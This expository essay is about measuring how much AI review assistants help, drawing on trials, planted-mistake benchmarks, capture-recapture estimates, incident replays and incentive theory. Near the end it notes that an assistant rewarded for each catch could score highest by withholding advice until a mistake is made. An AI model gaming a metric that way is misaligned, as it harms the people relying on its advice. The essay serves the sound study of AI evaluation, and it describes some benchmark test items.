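Saving 20 patients and harming none produces the same net total as saving 50 and harming 30, but the people who decide whether to keep the assistant may see the two results very differently. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) begins with the example of the robotaxi company Cruise. In September 2023, a report found that its cars in San Francisco had caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, Cruise took its taxis off the road everywhere, and about a year later its owner, General Motors, abandoned the business. The regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so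 the accident may not have been the only reason for the suspension. But a human driver would probably not have dragged the pedestrian, and the accidents that the cars had avoided left no victims for the news to report.

Lehner and Yeo, of the research organisation MITRE, turn this into a calculation about a clinic that uses AI to read scans. For every 1,000 patients, the AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. It also changes the number of false positives. If we count only whether the diagnoses are right, the AI raises the clinic's benefit per patient from 0.18 to 0.40 on an arbitrary scale.

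The clinic then has to consider what people will find out. A missed cancer often leads to an inquiry, while hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI come to light, each with a loss of 30 to the clinic, but only 1% of those found because of it do, each with a gain of 5. The clinic loses 0.24 per patient from the missed cancers (0.01 × 0.8 × 30) and gains about 0.001 from the ones found. With false positives included, its net loss is 0.152, so it would be better off without the AI, even though its patients would be worse off.

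These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can change the conclusion. If 70% of the misses were discovered instead of 80%, the clinic would end up at 0.182, slightly ahead. The difference in discovery rates is harder to dismiss, because in most kinds of work people investigate failures far more often than successes.

Lehner and Yeo also suggest changing how people use the AI to address this problem. In one of their simulations, doctors accept the AI's confident findings of cancer but read every other scan without its help. The AI then has almost no chance to make a doctor miss a cancer. In the version where doctors and the AI disagreed most, this kept about 85% of the benefit of accepting the AI's confident answers both when it finds cancer and when it rules cancer out. It would also make a trial easier to interpret, because if the AI cannot cause a missed cancer, the drop in missed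 cancers equals the number of patients whose cancer would have been missed without it.

### Designing a trial of an assistant

A company that wants to run such a trial must decide what to randomise. If it randomises by case, the same programmer has the assistant for some changes and works alone on others, which cancels out differences between people. But a programmer who reads a warning about a missing permission check on Monday may remember to add one on Tuesday, when the assistant is off. The work done without the assistant then improves too, so the trial understates the assistant's effect.

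Randomising by worker or by team avoids most of this problem but reduces precision, because one person's changes resemble each other. Suppose 20 programmers make 100 changes each, and the correlation between the results of two changes by the same person is only 0.02. The 2,000 changes then carry about as much information as 670 independent ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose the unit according to how participants influence one another. If programmers review each other's code, that probably means randomising whole teams.

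The comparison group may also use AI without permission. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas people in a drug trial can rarely get the experimental drug elsewhere. Even participants who follow the rules may come across AI in a search engine. If a fifth of the hospital's comparison group effectively had the assistant, harm in that group would be about 46 instead of 50, and the measured benefit would shrink from 20 to 16.

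Graders should not know which group the work came from, since those who expect the assistant to help may judge the assisted group more kindly. For a code review, this means removing the assistant's comments from the file first. Graders must also search equally hard for mistakes in both groups. If the company counted only the mistakes its staff recorded, the assisted group could look worse simply because the assistant had found more of them.

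Finally, a trial can compare three arms: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. Comparing the first two shows what the assistant adds, and comparing the last two shows whether people improve on the AI's results or make them worse by dismissing good warnings.

### A risk score for judges

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a simpler kind of assistant, the Public Safety Assessment, in this way. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return to court or to require a cash deposit. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

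In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases and decided without them in odd-numbered ones. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended when the judge did not see it. They analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, one for each person arrested, so that an earlier decision about someone would not affect a later case in the data.

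The design shows why counting how often people follow an assistant's advice is a misleading measure of its influence. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, but judges who had not seen it made the decision it would have recommended in 69.9% of cases. The tool therefore raised the rate of agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and requiring cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because it depends on how a person would have behaved if the judge had not required cash. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare the number of these mistakes in the two groups anyway. Suppose 700 people in each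 group would commit no crime if released without a deposit. The real number is unknown, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. If judges release 600 of these people without a deposit when they don't have the tool, and 620 when they do, needless demands for cash fall by 20, from 100 to 80. The difference would still be 20 if the unknown number were 750, so the researchers can measure it without knowing how many such mistakes either group contains.

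The researchers found that the tool did not significantly change how often judges made either kind of mistake. The trial had no arm in which the tool decided alone, so they could calculate only bounds when comparing the tool alone with the judges. The bounds still showed that the tool alone would have demanded cash needlessly more often than the judges did. So would Llama 3, an open language model that the researchers gave the same information. Overall, the data favoured the judges over the tool for anyone who considers a needless demand for cash at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime.

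Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these results as an illustration of their method because they had only part of the trial's data. The tool is also a points system that is far simpler than current assistants, and Llama 3 is an old model. Still, the result agrees with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review that concludes AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. A study of only the tool's predictions could have found them accurate and missed that they did not help the judges.

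### Rare harms, new models and individual credit

The Wisconsin trial also shows how little a trial can reveal about rare events. Of the 943 people whose judges did not see the scores, 49 were arrested again for a violent crime, compared with 60 of the 948 whose judges did. That is an increase of about one person per 100, but with so few people arrested again, the true effect could plausibly range from one fewer to three more per 100.

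Trialists usually reply that researchers can count mistakes instead of harms. In the software example, about 30 mistakes per 1,000 changes would get past the later checks without the assistant, causing about six harms, compared with 15 mistakes and about three harms with it. The company would need about 7,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in harms at the usual standard of evidence, but only about 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting the difference in mistakes. If harms were ten times rarer, detecting the difference in harms would take about 78,000 changes in each group. Counting mistakes requires fewer changes, but it doesn't show whether fewer mistakes mean less harm. Researchers who tested an assistant in Kenyan clinics faced the same problem.

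Another objection is that AI models change faster than trials finish. The Wisconsin researchers began assigning cases in 2017 and were still publishing interim results in 2025. By the time a company has tested an assistant this thoroughly, the assistant may no longer be on sale. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using the same version of the model throughout the study, so that the researchers at least know what they tested, and treating the result as evidence about that version and setting.

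A company with enough work could also keep a permanent comparison group, perhaps 5% of its changes chosen at random, that is done without the assistant, and use the latest version for the rest. It would then be measuring the effect of always using the latest assistant, which is closer to what it needs to know. The drawback is that some work always goes without help, which a hospital might find hard to justify once the evidence in favour of the assistant was strong.

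A trial also doesn't show which of the 50 corrections prevented harm. Trialists can answer that a company deciding whether to buy an assistant doesn't need to know. A company that wants to improve its assistant does need to know, and it could use a trial to adjust the scores in its log, scaling them down so that they total about three expected harms, the number a large enough trial would find, instead of the reviewers' 7.7. If the assistant also caused some harm, that three would be the harms it prevented minus the harms it caused, and the adjusted scores would give the corrections too little credit.

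## The case for testing assistants on planted mistakes and past failures

With both logs and trials, someone has to find the mistakes an assistant missed before anyone can count them. Software testers avoid this problem by putting mistakes into the work themselves and keeping a list. A company can calculate an assistant's recall using these *planted mistakes*, or using past failures whose causes engineers have already traced. It can also repeat the test within days when a new model comes out, while a trial may take months or years.

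### Estimating how many mistakes remain

In 1972, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting bugs in software, which testers call *error seeding*. The idea comes from the way biologists count fish, which the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) explains with an imaginary lake. Officials catch 1,000 chub, tag them and put them back. Over the following weeks, fishermen catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. There seem to be six untagged chub for every tagged one, so the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub.

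Planted bugs serve the same purpose in software as tagged fish do in estimating a fish population. Suppose a company plants 100 bugs in a program, and a tester finds 70 of them along with 35 real ones. If the tester finds real bugs just as easily as planted ones, the 35 are also 70% of the real bugs, so the program had 50 real bugs (35 ÷ 0.7) and 15 are still there.

The estimate gets more precise as the company plants more bugs. Finding 70 out of 100 planted bugs is consistent with a true recall of about 60% to 78%, which puts the number of real bugs between roughly 45 and 58. If the company had planted only ten bugs and the tester had found seven, the range would be about 39 to 88 real bugs.

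The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the total number of real mistakes, which is missing from an ordinary log of warnings. If the company in the software example had planted 50 extra mistakes and the assistant had caught 30 of them, the company could have calculated that recall was 60% and that the 60 real catches came from about 100 real mistakes.

### Two checkers and their overlap

Companies can also estimate the total number of mistakes without planting any, by having two people check the same work separately. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits this version to M. Hyman. Suppose Anna finds 30 mistakes, Ben finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. Ben found 15 of Anna's 30, which suggests that he finds about half of all mistakes. If his 20 are about half of the total, there are about 40 mistakes. Anna and Ben found 35 different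 mistakes together, so about five remain.

The mathematician George Pólya applied this reasoning to misprints, as *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) recounts. If a text has *e* errors and two proofreaders find shares *p* and *q* of them, their lists contain about *a* = *pe* and *b* = *qe* errors. If the proofreaders work independently, about *c* = *pqe* errors appear on both lists. Then *p* and *q* cancel out in *ab*/*c*, which is approximately *e*, so the number of errors can be estimated without knowing how good either proofreader is.

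The formula works if one checker is just as likely to find a mistake whether or not the other finds it. This condition usually fails when some mistakes are easier to find than others. The table shows what happens when a document has 100 mistakes and each checker finds 50.

| What the checkers find | Found by both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of finding any mistake | 25 | 100 | 100 |
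| Each finds 80% of the 50 easy mistakes and 20% of the 50 hard ones | 34 | 74 | 100 |
| Anna finds 80% of the mistakes in the numbers and 20% of those in the wording, and Ben does the reverse | 16 | 156 | 100 |

When both checkers find the easy mistakes and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low. In the table's middle row, Anna and Ben have found 66 different mistakes and would conclude that about eight remain, when 34 do. If the checkers are good at finding different kinds of mistakes, as in the bottom row, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation* compares such checkers to people fishing in different waters.

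The formula's estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. In one of that report's examples, a program has 100 bugs and the two lists contain 20 and 25. If five bugs are on both lists, the estimate is correct. If only four are, it rises to 125, and if six are, it falls to 83.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, checked such estimates against documents whose defects they knew. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected descriptions of what various programs should do. One description, for a cash machine, was 17 pages long and contained 29 defects. The defects were real mistakes the writers had made while drafting. Briand and colleagues took every possible group of inspectors of a given size, estimated the number of defects from each group's lists, and compared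 the estimate with the true number.

The estimates tended to be too low. With two or three inspectors, no formula worked well, and the best one for groups of three was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five inspectors, formulas that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues considered low estimates more dangerous than high ones, because a team that thinks a document is nearly clean will stop looking.

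The worst case would be a company that used copies of one AI model as its inspectors. If the same model reads a document twice and finds the same 50 mistakes each time, the formula gives a total of 50, which suggests that none are left.

### Research papers with planted mistakes

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 mistakes in ten open-access psychology papers, ten in each. Working with Claude, Litvak listed 62 kinds of error, from wrong statistics to unsupported claims about cause and effect, and then wrote mistakes to match. AI models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made harder ones, partly by deleting information. For example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed, and cut the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

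Two paid review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, and general-purpose models from three companies then reviewed the papers. Another AI model decided which of their comments matched the planted mistakes. The table gives some of the results.

| System | Planted mistakes caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per catch | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
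| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | about $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 | subscription |

The general-purpose models together caught 91 mistakes, and adding the paid services raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional mistakes, so the gain came from using different models.

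All seven mistakes that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statements that its authors had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only those that worked. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but none of the systems did.

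These seven mistakes also show that AI checkers are far from independent. All eleven systems for which Litvak lists results missed the same seven out of 100 planted mistakes. If each system had missed mistakes independently at its own rate, the chance of all eleven missing a particular one would have been about 1 in 6,500. An overlap estimate using the systems' lists would probably have left out most of these seven, which were known only because they had been planted.

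GPT-5.5's score of 71 is less informative than it seems, because it depends on how hard the mistakes were to catch, and Litvak kept adjusting them until the models missed some. The kinds of mistake the models missed and the gain from pooling the models are more informative. Litvak also did not check all 100 mistakes by hand, and warns that gaps of a few points between systems mean little. The runs took place from March to June 2026, and newer models may do better.

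Litvak did not measure false alarms either. The high-reasoning version of GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch 71 mistakes. Some of the other comments may have pointed to real faults already in the papers, and some may have been wrong. Experts would have to check them all to find out. Until they do, a system could improve its score just by commenting on more passages, and in Litvak's results the systems that caught more mistakes generally also made more comments.

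### A larger test across eight fields

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) automated the planting of mistakes. They collected 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. A program picked out passages where a mistake could go, such as equations, proofs and descriptions of experiments. One AI model wrote the altered passage and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Another model rejected alterations that looked like typos or were not mistakes.

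A system caught a mistake only if its comment quoted the altered passage and an AI judge agreed that the explanation identified the planted mistake. The best result came from OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of its definitions and claims. Using GPT-5.5 on a subset of 24 papers, it caught 71.6% of the mistakes, compared with 59.8% for GPT-5.5 with a single prompt and no running summary. Six models used with the program together caught 83.3%.

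The similarity to Litvak's top score is mostly a coincidence, since each study set its own level of difficulty. The differences between kinds of mistake within the study are more informative. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85.2% of mistakes in experiments, 83.3% of false claims and 70.0% of faulty arguments, but only 47.3% of small changes to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign. The error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October was also a sign error.

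Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of the planted mistakes by hand. They judged 33 to be real mistakes, two not to be mistakes, and five to be ambiguous. A checker loses credit when it rightly ignores a harmless alteration, so true recall may be somewhat higher than reported. It could also be lower, because AI models wrote and selected the mistakes and may have favoured the sort that AI models notice.

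This study did not measure precision either, but it collected votes from members of the public who used OpenAIReview. Users saw 27,587 comments and voted on 690 of them, with 407 likes and 283 dislikes. An AI judge classed 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. These figures do not give a precision rate, because only 2.5% of comments received a vote and the people who voted may not be typical.

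Some faults are also hard to plant. A tester can flip a sign in a sound paper, but can't easily make the whole paper ask the wrong question. When Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments with those of human reviewers on 70 conference papers, people wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as whether it was original.

### Wrong answers predicted in advance

In the tests on research papers, each system was asked to find faults. In ordinary work, an assistant often has to notice problems that nobody asked it to look for. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests this with 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong. The model gets documents and a request, with no hint that anything is unusual.

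In one task, a manager asks for a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer whose behaviour has driven three colleagues to quit. The documents show that the engineer once sued an employer for wrongful dismissal and is the only person who understands three critical systems. An ordinary plan might include taking part in code reviews as a goal. The engineer could then sue and say that colleagues had refused to cooperate, and the manager could not prove otherwise. The plan should therefore contain only goals the engineer can meet alone, and require written instructions for the three systems. Every leading model that Maloo tested wrote an ordinary plan.

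Another task describes a scheme that pays developers for finding bugs. Reported bugs have risen by 316%, but 67% of them were found by the developer who wrote the code. The models praised the scheme's success, and none pointed out that developers might be creating bugs so they can be paid for finding them.

Maloo wrote down the likely wrong answers before testing any model and built the scoring around them. Each task has five mandatory criteria, and a model that fails any of them scores zero. A model that passes all five scores 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*, where *g* is the share of additional thoroughness criteria it meets and *i* is the share of additional excellence criteria it meets. In 74% of tasks, at least one mandatory criterion requires the model to avoid a specific wrong answer.

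The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the mandatory criteria in 27.9% of tasks. In the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the thoroughness criteria. A grader who gave partial credit would have rated many of these answers as decent, even though acting on them could have done damage. This is a good reason to score a task by whether the model avoided the mistake the task was designed around, at least when that mistake would ruin the work.

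Maloo did not have professionals attempt the tasks, so the low scores do not show that people would have done better. Maloo also did not repeat the tasks with hints, so it is unclear whether a model failed because it overlooked the problem or because it could not have solved it anyway. The models were also doing the work themselves rather than checking someone else's. A model that writes an ordinary plan would probably not warn a manager against one, but KWBench does not test that directly.

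### Replaying real incidents

A company can test an assistant on past mistakes that did damage instead of inventing new ones. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes such a test at Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. The company picked out past incidents and reconstructed the code changes that had contributed to them. It then had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, review each change as though the programmer had just submitted it. Datadog showed Codex's comments to the engineers responsible for each incident and asked whether the comments would have made a difference. The engineers said yes for more than ten incidents, or about 22% of those tested.

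All of the changes had passed Datadog's code review and later contributed to an incident. So unlike a test with planted mistakes, this one shows that Codex found problems human reviewers had missed, and that those problems did harm. If the engineers were right and would have acted on the comments, Codex would have prevented harm in each of these cases.

The engineers may have been wrong, though. They already knew what had failed, and a comment about a missing test looks much more important to someone who has spent a night fixing a problem the test would have caught. The same engineer might have dismissed it on an ordinary afternoon with a dozen other comments to read.

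OpenAI's account also doesn't include a count of false alarms. Suppose Datadog makes 100 harmless changes for every one that leads to an incident, and Codex gives a serious warning about 10% of the harmless ones. For every 50 incidents, engineers would get about 11 useful warnings and 500 useless ones. If Codex warned about only 1% of harmless changes, there would be 50 useless warnings, and the tool would be far more useful. A replay that includes only changes that caused incidents can't measure how often Codex warns about harmless ones.

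Datadog could deal with both problems by mixing the incident changes with harmless ones from the same period. Engineers would read the comments without knowing which changes had caused incidents, then say which ones they would have held back. The share of incident changes they held back would measure the benefit, and the share of harmless ones would measure part of the downside.

The 22% is also rough, because more than ten cases at 22% implies only about 50 incidents, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. OpenAI sells Codex and published the account as a customer story. The story reports that Codex did better than the other tools Datadog tried, but does not name them or give their results. The figure is still a sign that AI review can find serious bugs that experienced people missed, but it is weak evidence for how many incidents Codex would prevent at another company.

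A company has a limited number of past failures to test on, and all of them are mistakes that its existing checks missed, so the results do not apply to mistakes in general. If an incident is public, the model's training data may include accounts of it. Testers also have to restore the code as it was at the time, because a later comment or test could reveal the answer.

### Are planted mistakes like real ones?

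The main objection to planting mistakes is that it only measures how well an assistant finds the mistakes testers thought of. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this to estimating the number of trout in a lake by counting chub. If chub are easier to catch, the estimate for trout will be wrong. Biologists could fix this by tagging some trout, but testers cannot put a real bug back and search for it as if they had never found it.

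According to Briand and colleagues, the software reliability expert John Musa argued that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. That would make a program look cleaner than it is. Suppose the tester who found 70% of the planted bugs found only 50% of the real ones. The 35 real bugs the tester found would then be half of 70, leaving 35 in the program instead of the estimated 15.

Software researchers have studied this question with *mutants*, copies of a program that each contain one small change, such as < in place of <=. They judge a set of automatic tests by the share of mutants it detects. They assume that competent programmers write nearly correct code, so most real bugs are also small, and that tests good enough to detect small bugs will detect most complicated ones too.

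In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues compared mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted errors, with 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real bugs, even when they ran the same amount of the code. For 73% of the real bugs, the tests that exposed the bug also detected mutants that other tests missed. For 17%, no mutant was a good substitute, often because the repair required a different algorithm or the removal of code. Mutants therefore work fairly well for comparing sets of tests, but they don't represent a sizeable group of bugs. Just and colleagues studied automatic tests, so the same percentages may not hold for an AI model that reads research papers.

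Even if each planted mistake is realistic, the mixture may not be. Litvak spread the mistakes evenly over the categories, but does not know how common each category is in real papers. Based on Nguyen and colleagues' results, their best system would catch about 57% of real mistakes if 70% were small changes to the mathematics and the rest were divided equally among the three other categories. It would catch about 76% if only 10% were changes to the mathematics.

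Litvak suggests estimating the real mixture by running the best checkers on unaltered papers and correcting for what they miss. If checkers catch only 10% of one kind of planted mistake, each mistake of that kind they find in a real paper would count as ten. But this fails for kinds they never catch, because there are no finds to multiply, and the seven omissions suggest that such kinds exist.

For these reasons, the share of planted mistakes an assistant catches is more reliable for comparing two assistants than for predicting what either will catch in use. Planted mistakes also help reveal blind spots. An assistant that misses an obvious planted omission will probably miss real omissions too, however common or rare they are among real mistakes. Researchers who test AI systems for safety also plant flaws to find blind spots.

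### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Testers usually plant far more mistakes than a checker would meet in normal work, because they want results quickly. This can distort a test of human checkers. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test at the higher rate would have shown 93% recall for people who found only 70% of the rare targets.

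The effect does not disappear with training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It also reports that Wolfe tried seven changes to the task to reduce misses, including having people work in pairs and making them respond more slowly. The only change that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but this also increased false alarms.

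Many countries already require airports to use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. Supervisors track each screener's results and give more training to anyone who falls below a monthly standard. Gerald Weinberg suggested something similar for programmers in 1970, inspired by a practice that kept military radar operators alert.

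Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such inserted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students afterwards that the T had been there, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less.

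However, the benefit depended on which targets were inserted. When students in another experiment looked for both T and O, detection improved more for the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that the students were looking towards shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most, rather than searching more of the display. Becker and colleagues conclude that inserted targets have to resemble the real ones closely. An airport that inserted only guns might therefore do little to improve the detection of explosives. Inserted targets are also not always the best remedy. In a breast screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

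An AI model that reviews each document separately is not influenced by a long run of clean ones, so rarity may affect it less. But it may flag more text as wrong if its instructions suggest that a document contains errors, so testers should use the instructions it will have in practice. The effect still applies to the people who work with an assistant. In the software example, corrections halve the number of mistakes, so colleagues who review the code afterwards will see mistakes half as often and may miss a larger share of them.

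A company could measure this by planting mistakes in live work and seeing which ones survive every check. Half would go into changes that programmers make with the assistant and half into changes they make without it. If planted mistakes behaved like the real ones in the example, 15% would survive with the assistant and 30% without it. About 120 planted mistakes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting one in every ten changes, to keep them fairly rare, would require 1,200 changes in each group, not many fewer than the 1,500 needed when counting real mistakes. Grading would take less work, however, because the company would have a list of where the planted mistakes are and nobody would have to search for them. The list must be complete, because the company has to remove every surviving planted mistake before release to avoid shipping bugs it introduced.

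## The case against scoring catches

A log of catches and a test with planted mistakes both score an assistant higher when it catches more. Some safety researchers think this draws attention to the wrong events, because most of what keeps work safe happens before there is any mistake to catch. Economists who study incentives also object that once catches earn money or praise, people and AI systems have a reason to produce more of them, whether or not the work improves.

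### Safety as things going right

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) criticises the way hospitals think about safety. The usual approach, which the paper calls Safety-I, defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong, so safety managers look for failures and fix their causes. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, they study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. The paper proposes Safety-II instead, which defines safety as the ability to make as many things as possible go right under changing conditions.

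The argument starts from the claim that work succeeds because people adjust to situations that written procedures can't cover. Doctors and nurses constantly adjust to missing information, limited time and what their colleagues are doing. These adjustments usually work, but occasionally the same adjustments combine badly and a patient is hurt. Suppose a nurse prepares drugs before the written order arrives. On most days patients get their treatment sooner, but one day the doctor changes the order at the last minute. An investigator who studies only that day will want to ban the shortcut, without knowing how often it had helped.

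The organisational psychologist Karl Weick had made a similar point about air traffic control and NASA in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987). He described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". It is a non-event because nothing happens that anyone would report, and dynamic because people have to keep adjusting to keep it that way. A controller who slows one aircraft slightly, so that it never comes close to another, leaves no near miss to log.

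Under Safety-I, a perfectly safe hospital would have "nothing to measure", as Hollnagel and colleagues put it, and its managers could not show that their safety budget had achieved anything. Hollnagel and colleagues want safety staff to study ordinary work instead. Staff would observe how people really do their jobs on the wards and choose what to examine by how often it happens rather than how serious it is. One method they recommend is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which an analyst lists the functions the work depends on, describes how each varies, and traces how the variations affect one another. The analyst then looks for ways to monitor these interactions and dampen the dangerous ones.

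At a software company, for example, programmers might submit large changes late on Fridays. Reviewers skim them because they expect the tests to find any bugs, and testers skip the slowest tests because a reviewer has approved the code. Each of these habits saves time and normally does no harm. The analysis could show that the habits are dangerous together before a bug gets through, when a log of catches would still be empty.

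But counting successes instead of failures adds no information by itself. In the software example, the assistant would raise the number of changes free of serious mistakes at release from 970 to 985 out of 1,000. The 15 extra successes are the same 15 prevented mistakes, and they are just as hard to observe. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that a budget is easier to defend with a number that rises with safety. They may be right about how managers react, but their stronger argument is about what people should study.

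Choosing events by frequency can also draw attention away from the most serious ones. Two of the NRC's nuclear precursors accounted for most of the total risk, and an analyst who chose by frequency would have spent nearly all their time on the others. Hollnagel and colleagues reply that small, frequent events are easier to understand and change. They also call the two approaches complementary, and accept that there is less need for adjustment in well-engineered systems such as aviation.

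In *Safety III* (2020), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson rejects their account of the usual approach, arguing that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The NRC's analysis of the Duane Arnold storm supports this, since it gave credit to portable pumps that nobody had switched on. But her objection is about the history of safety engineering, so it does not help a company whose assistant gives advice so early that the log stays empty.

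### Good advice leaves nothing to catch

Hollnagel and colleagues point out that early responses usually take less effort, because the problem has had less time to spread. An assistant can respond earliest by giving advice before anyone has made a mistake.

Suppose the software company tries two assistants. One checks finished changes, as in the original example. The other talks to programmers before they start, reminds them which users should have access to what, and suggests a simpler design. It never looks at the finished code, but programmers who use it make 40 serious mistakes instead of 100. The later checks remove 70% of the mistakes that reach them. The last column shows an assistant that does both jobs.

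| | No assistant | Checks afterwards | Advises beforehand | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Catches | 0 | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| Corrections | 0 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Mistakes left at release | 30 | 15 | 12 | 6 |

The adviser leaves fewer mistakes than the checker but scores zero for catches. If the company starts with the checker and then adds advice, catches fall from 60 to 24 while mistakes left at release fall from 15 to 6. A manager who watched only the catches would think the assistant had got worse. An assistant rewarded for each catch would score highest by withholding advice until the programmer had made the mistake.

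A log of catches could include some early advice, such as the assistant's objection to a faulty plan that a programmer has written down. But much good advice arrives before there is a plan, and then nobody can say which mistakes the programmer would have made.

A trial avoids this problem because it compares the 30 mistakes that remain without an assistant with the 12 that remain when people use the adviser, regardless of when the help came. Planted mistakes are less useful here, since testers can't plant a bug in code that nobody has written. But they can put a trap in the request, as Maloo did in KWBench.

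### Paying for the part that can be counted

The economic objection applies even when all the useful work consists of catches, but it is strongest when some of it does not. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) argues that many jobs pay a fixed wage, even when the employer could measure some of the results, because most jobs have several parts and paying for the ones that are easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. It mentions the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own rating.

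In their simplest model, a builder is remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or "helpful advice". The model assumes that the builder cares only about the total hours worked, not how they are divided between tasks, and is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. It also assumes that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured part.

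If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, the builder earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on detail, so every hour goes to speed and the job is worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to prefer either and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though speed is valuable and measurable.

Those assumptions are extreme, but Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula. Let *m* and *u* be the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and let *d* be the number of hours the unmeasured task loses for each hour added to the measured one. The best rate of reward for the measured task is *m* − *du*, scaled down if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.

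Suppose an extra hour of checking code is worth $60 and an extra hour of advice is worth $100. If each hour of checking displaces half an hour of advice, the net value is $10, so a small reward for catches is justified. If it displaces a full hour, the net value is −$40, and rewarding catches does harm. Checking may also make advice easier to give, because the reviewer learns the code. In that case, the reward for catches should be higher than if the two tasks were unrelated.

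This is a theory, although some facts fit it. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent agents when it was hard to measure what each person sold. A vendor paid for each catch is in much the same position as the builder. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common in an AI model, and useful behaviour that is not rewarded may become rarer, even though the model does not get tired or want money.

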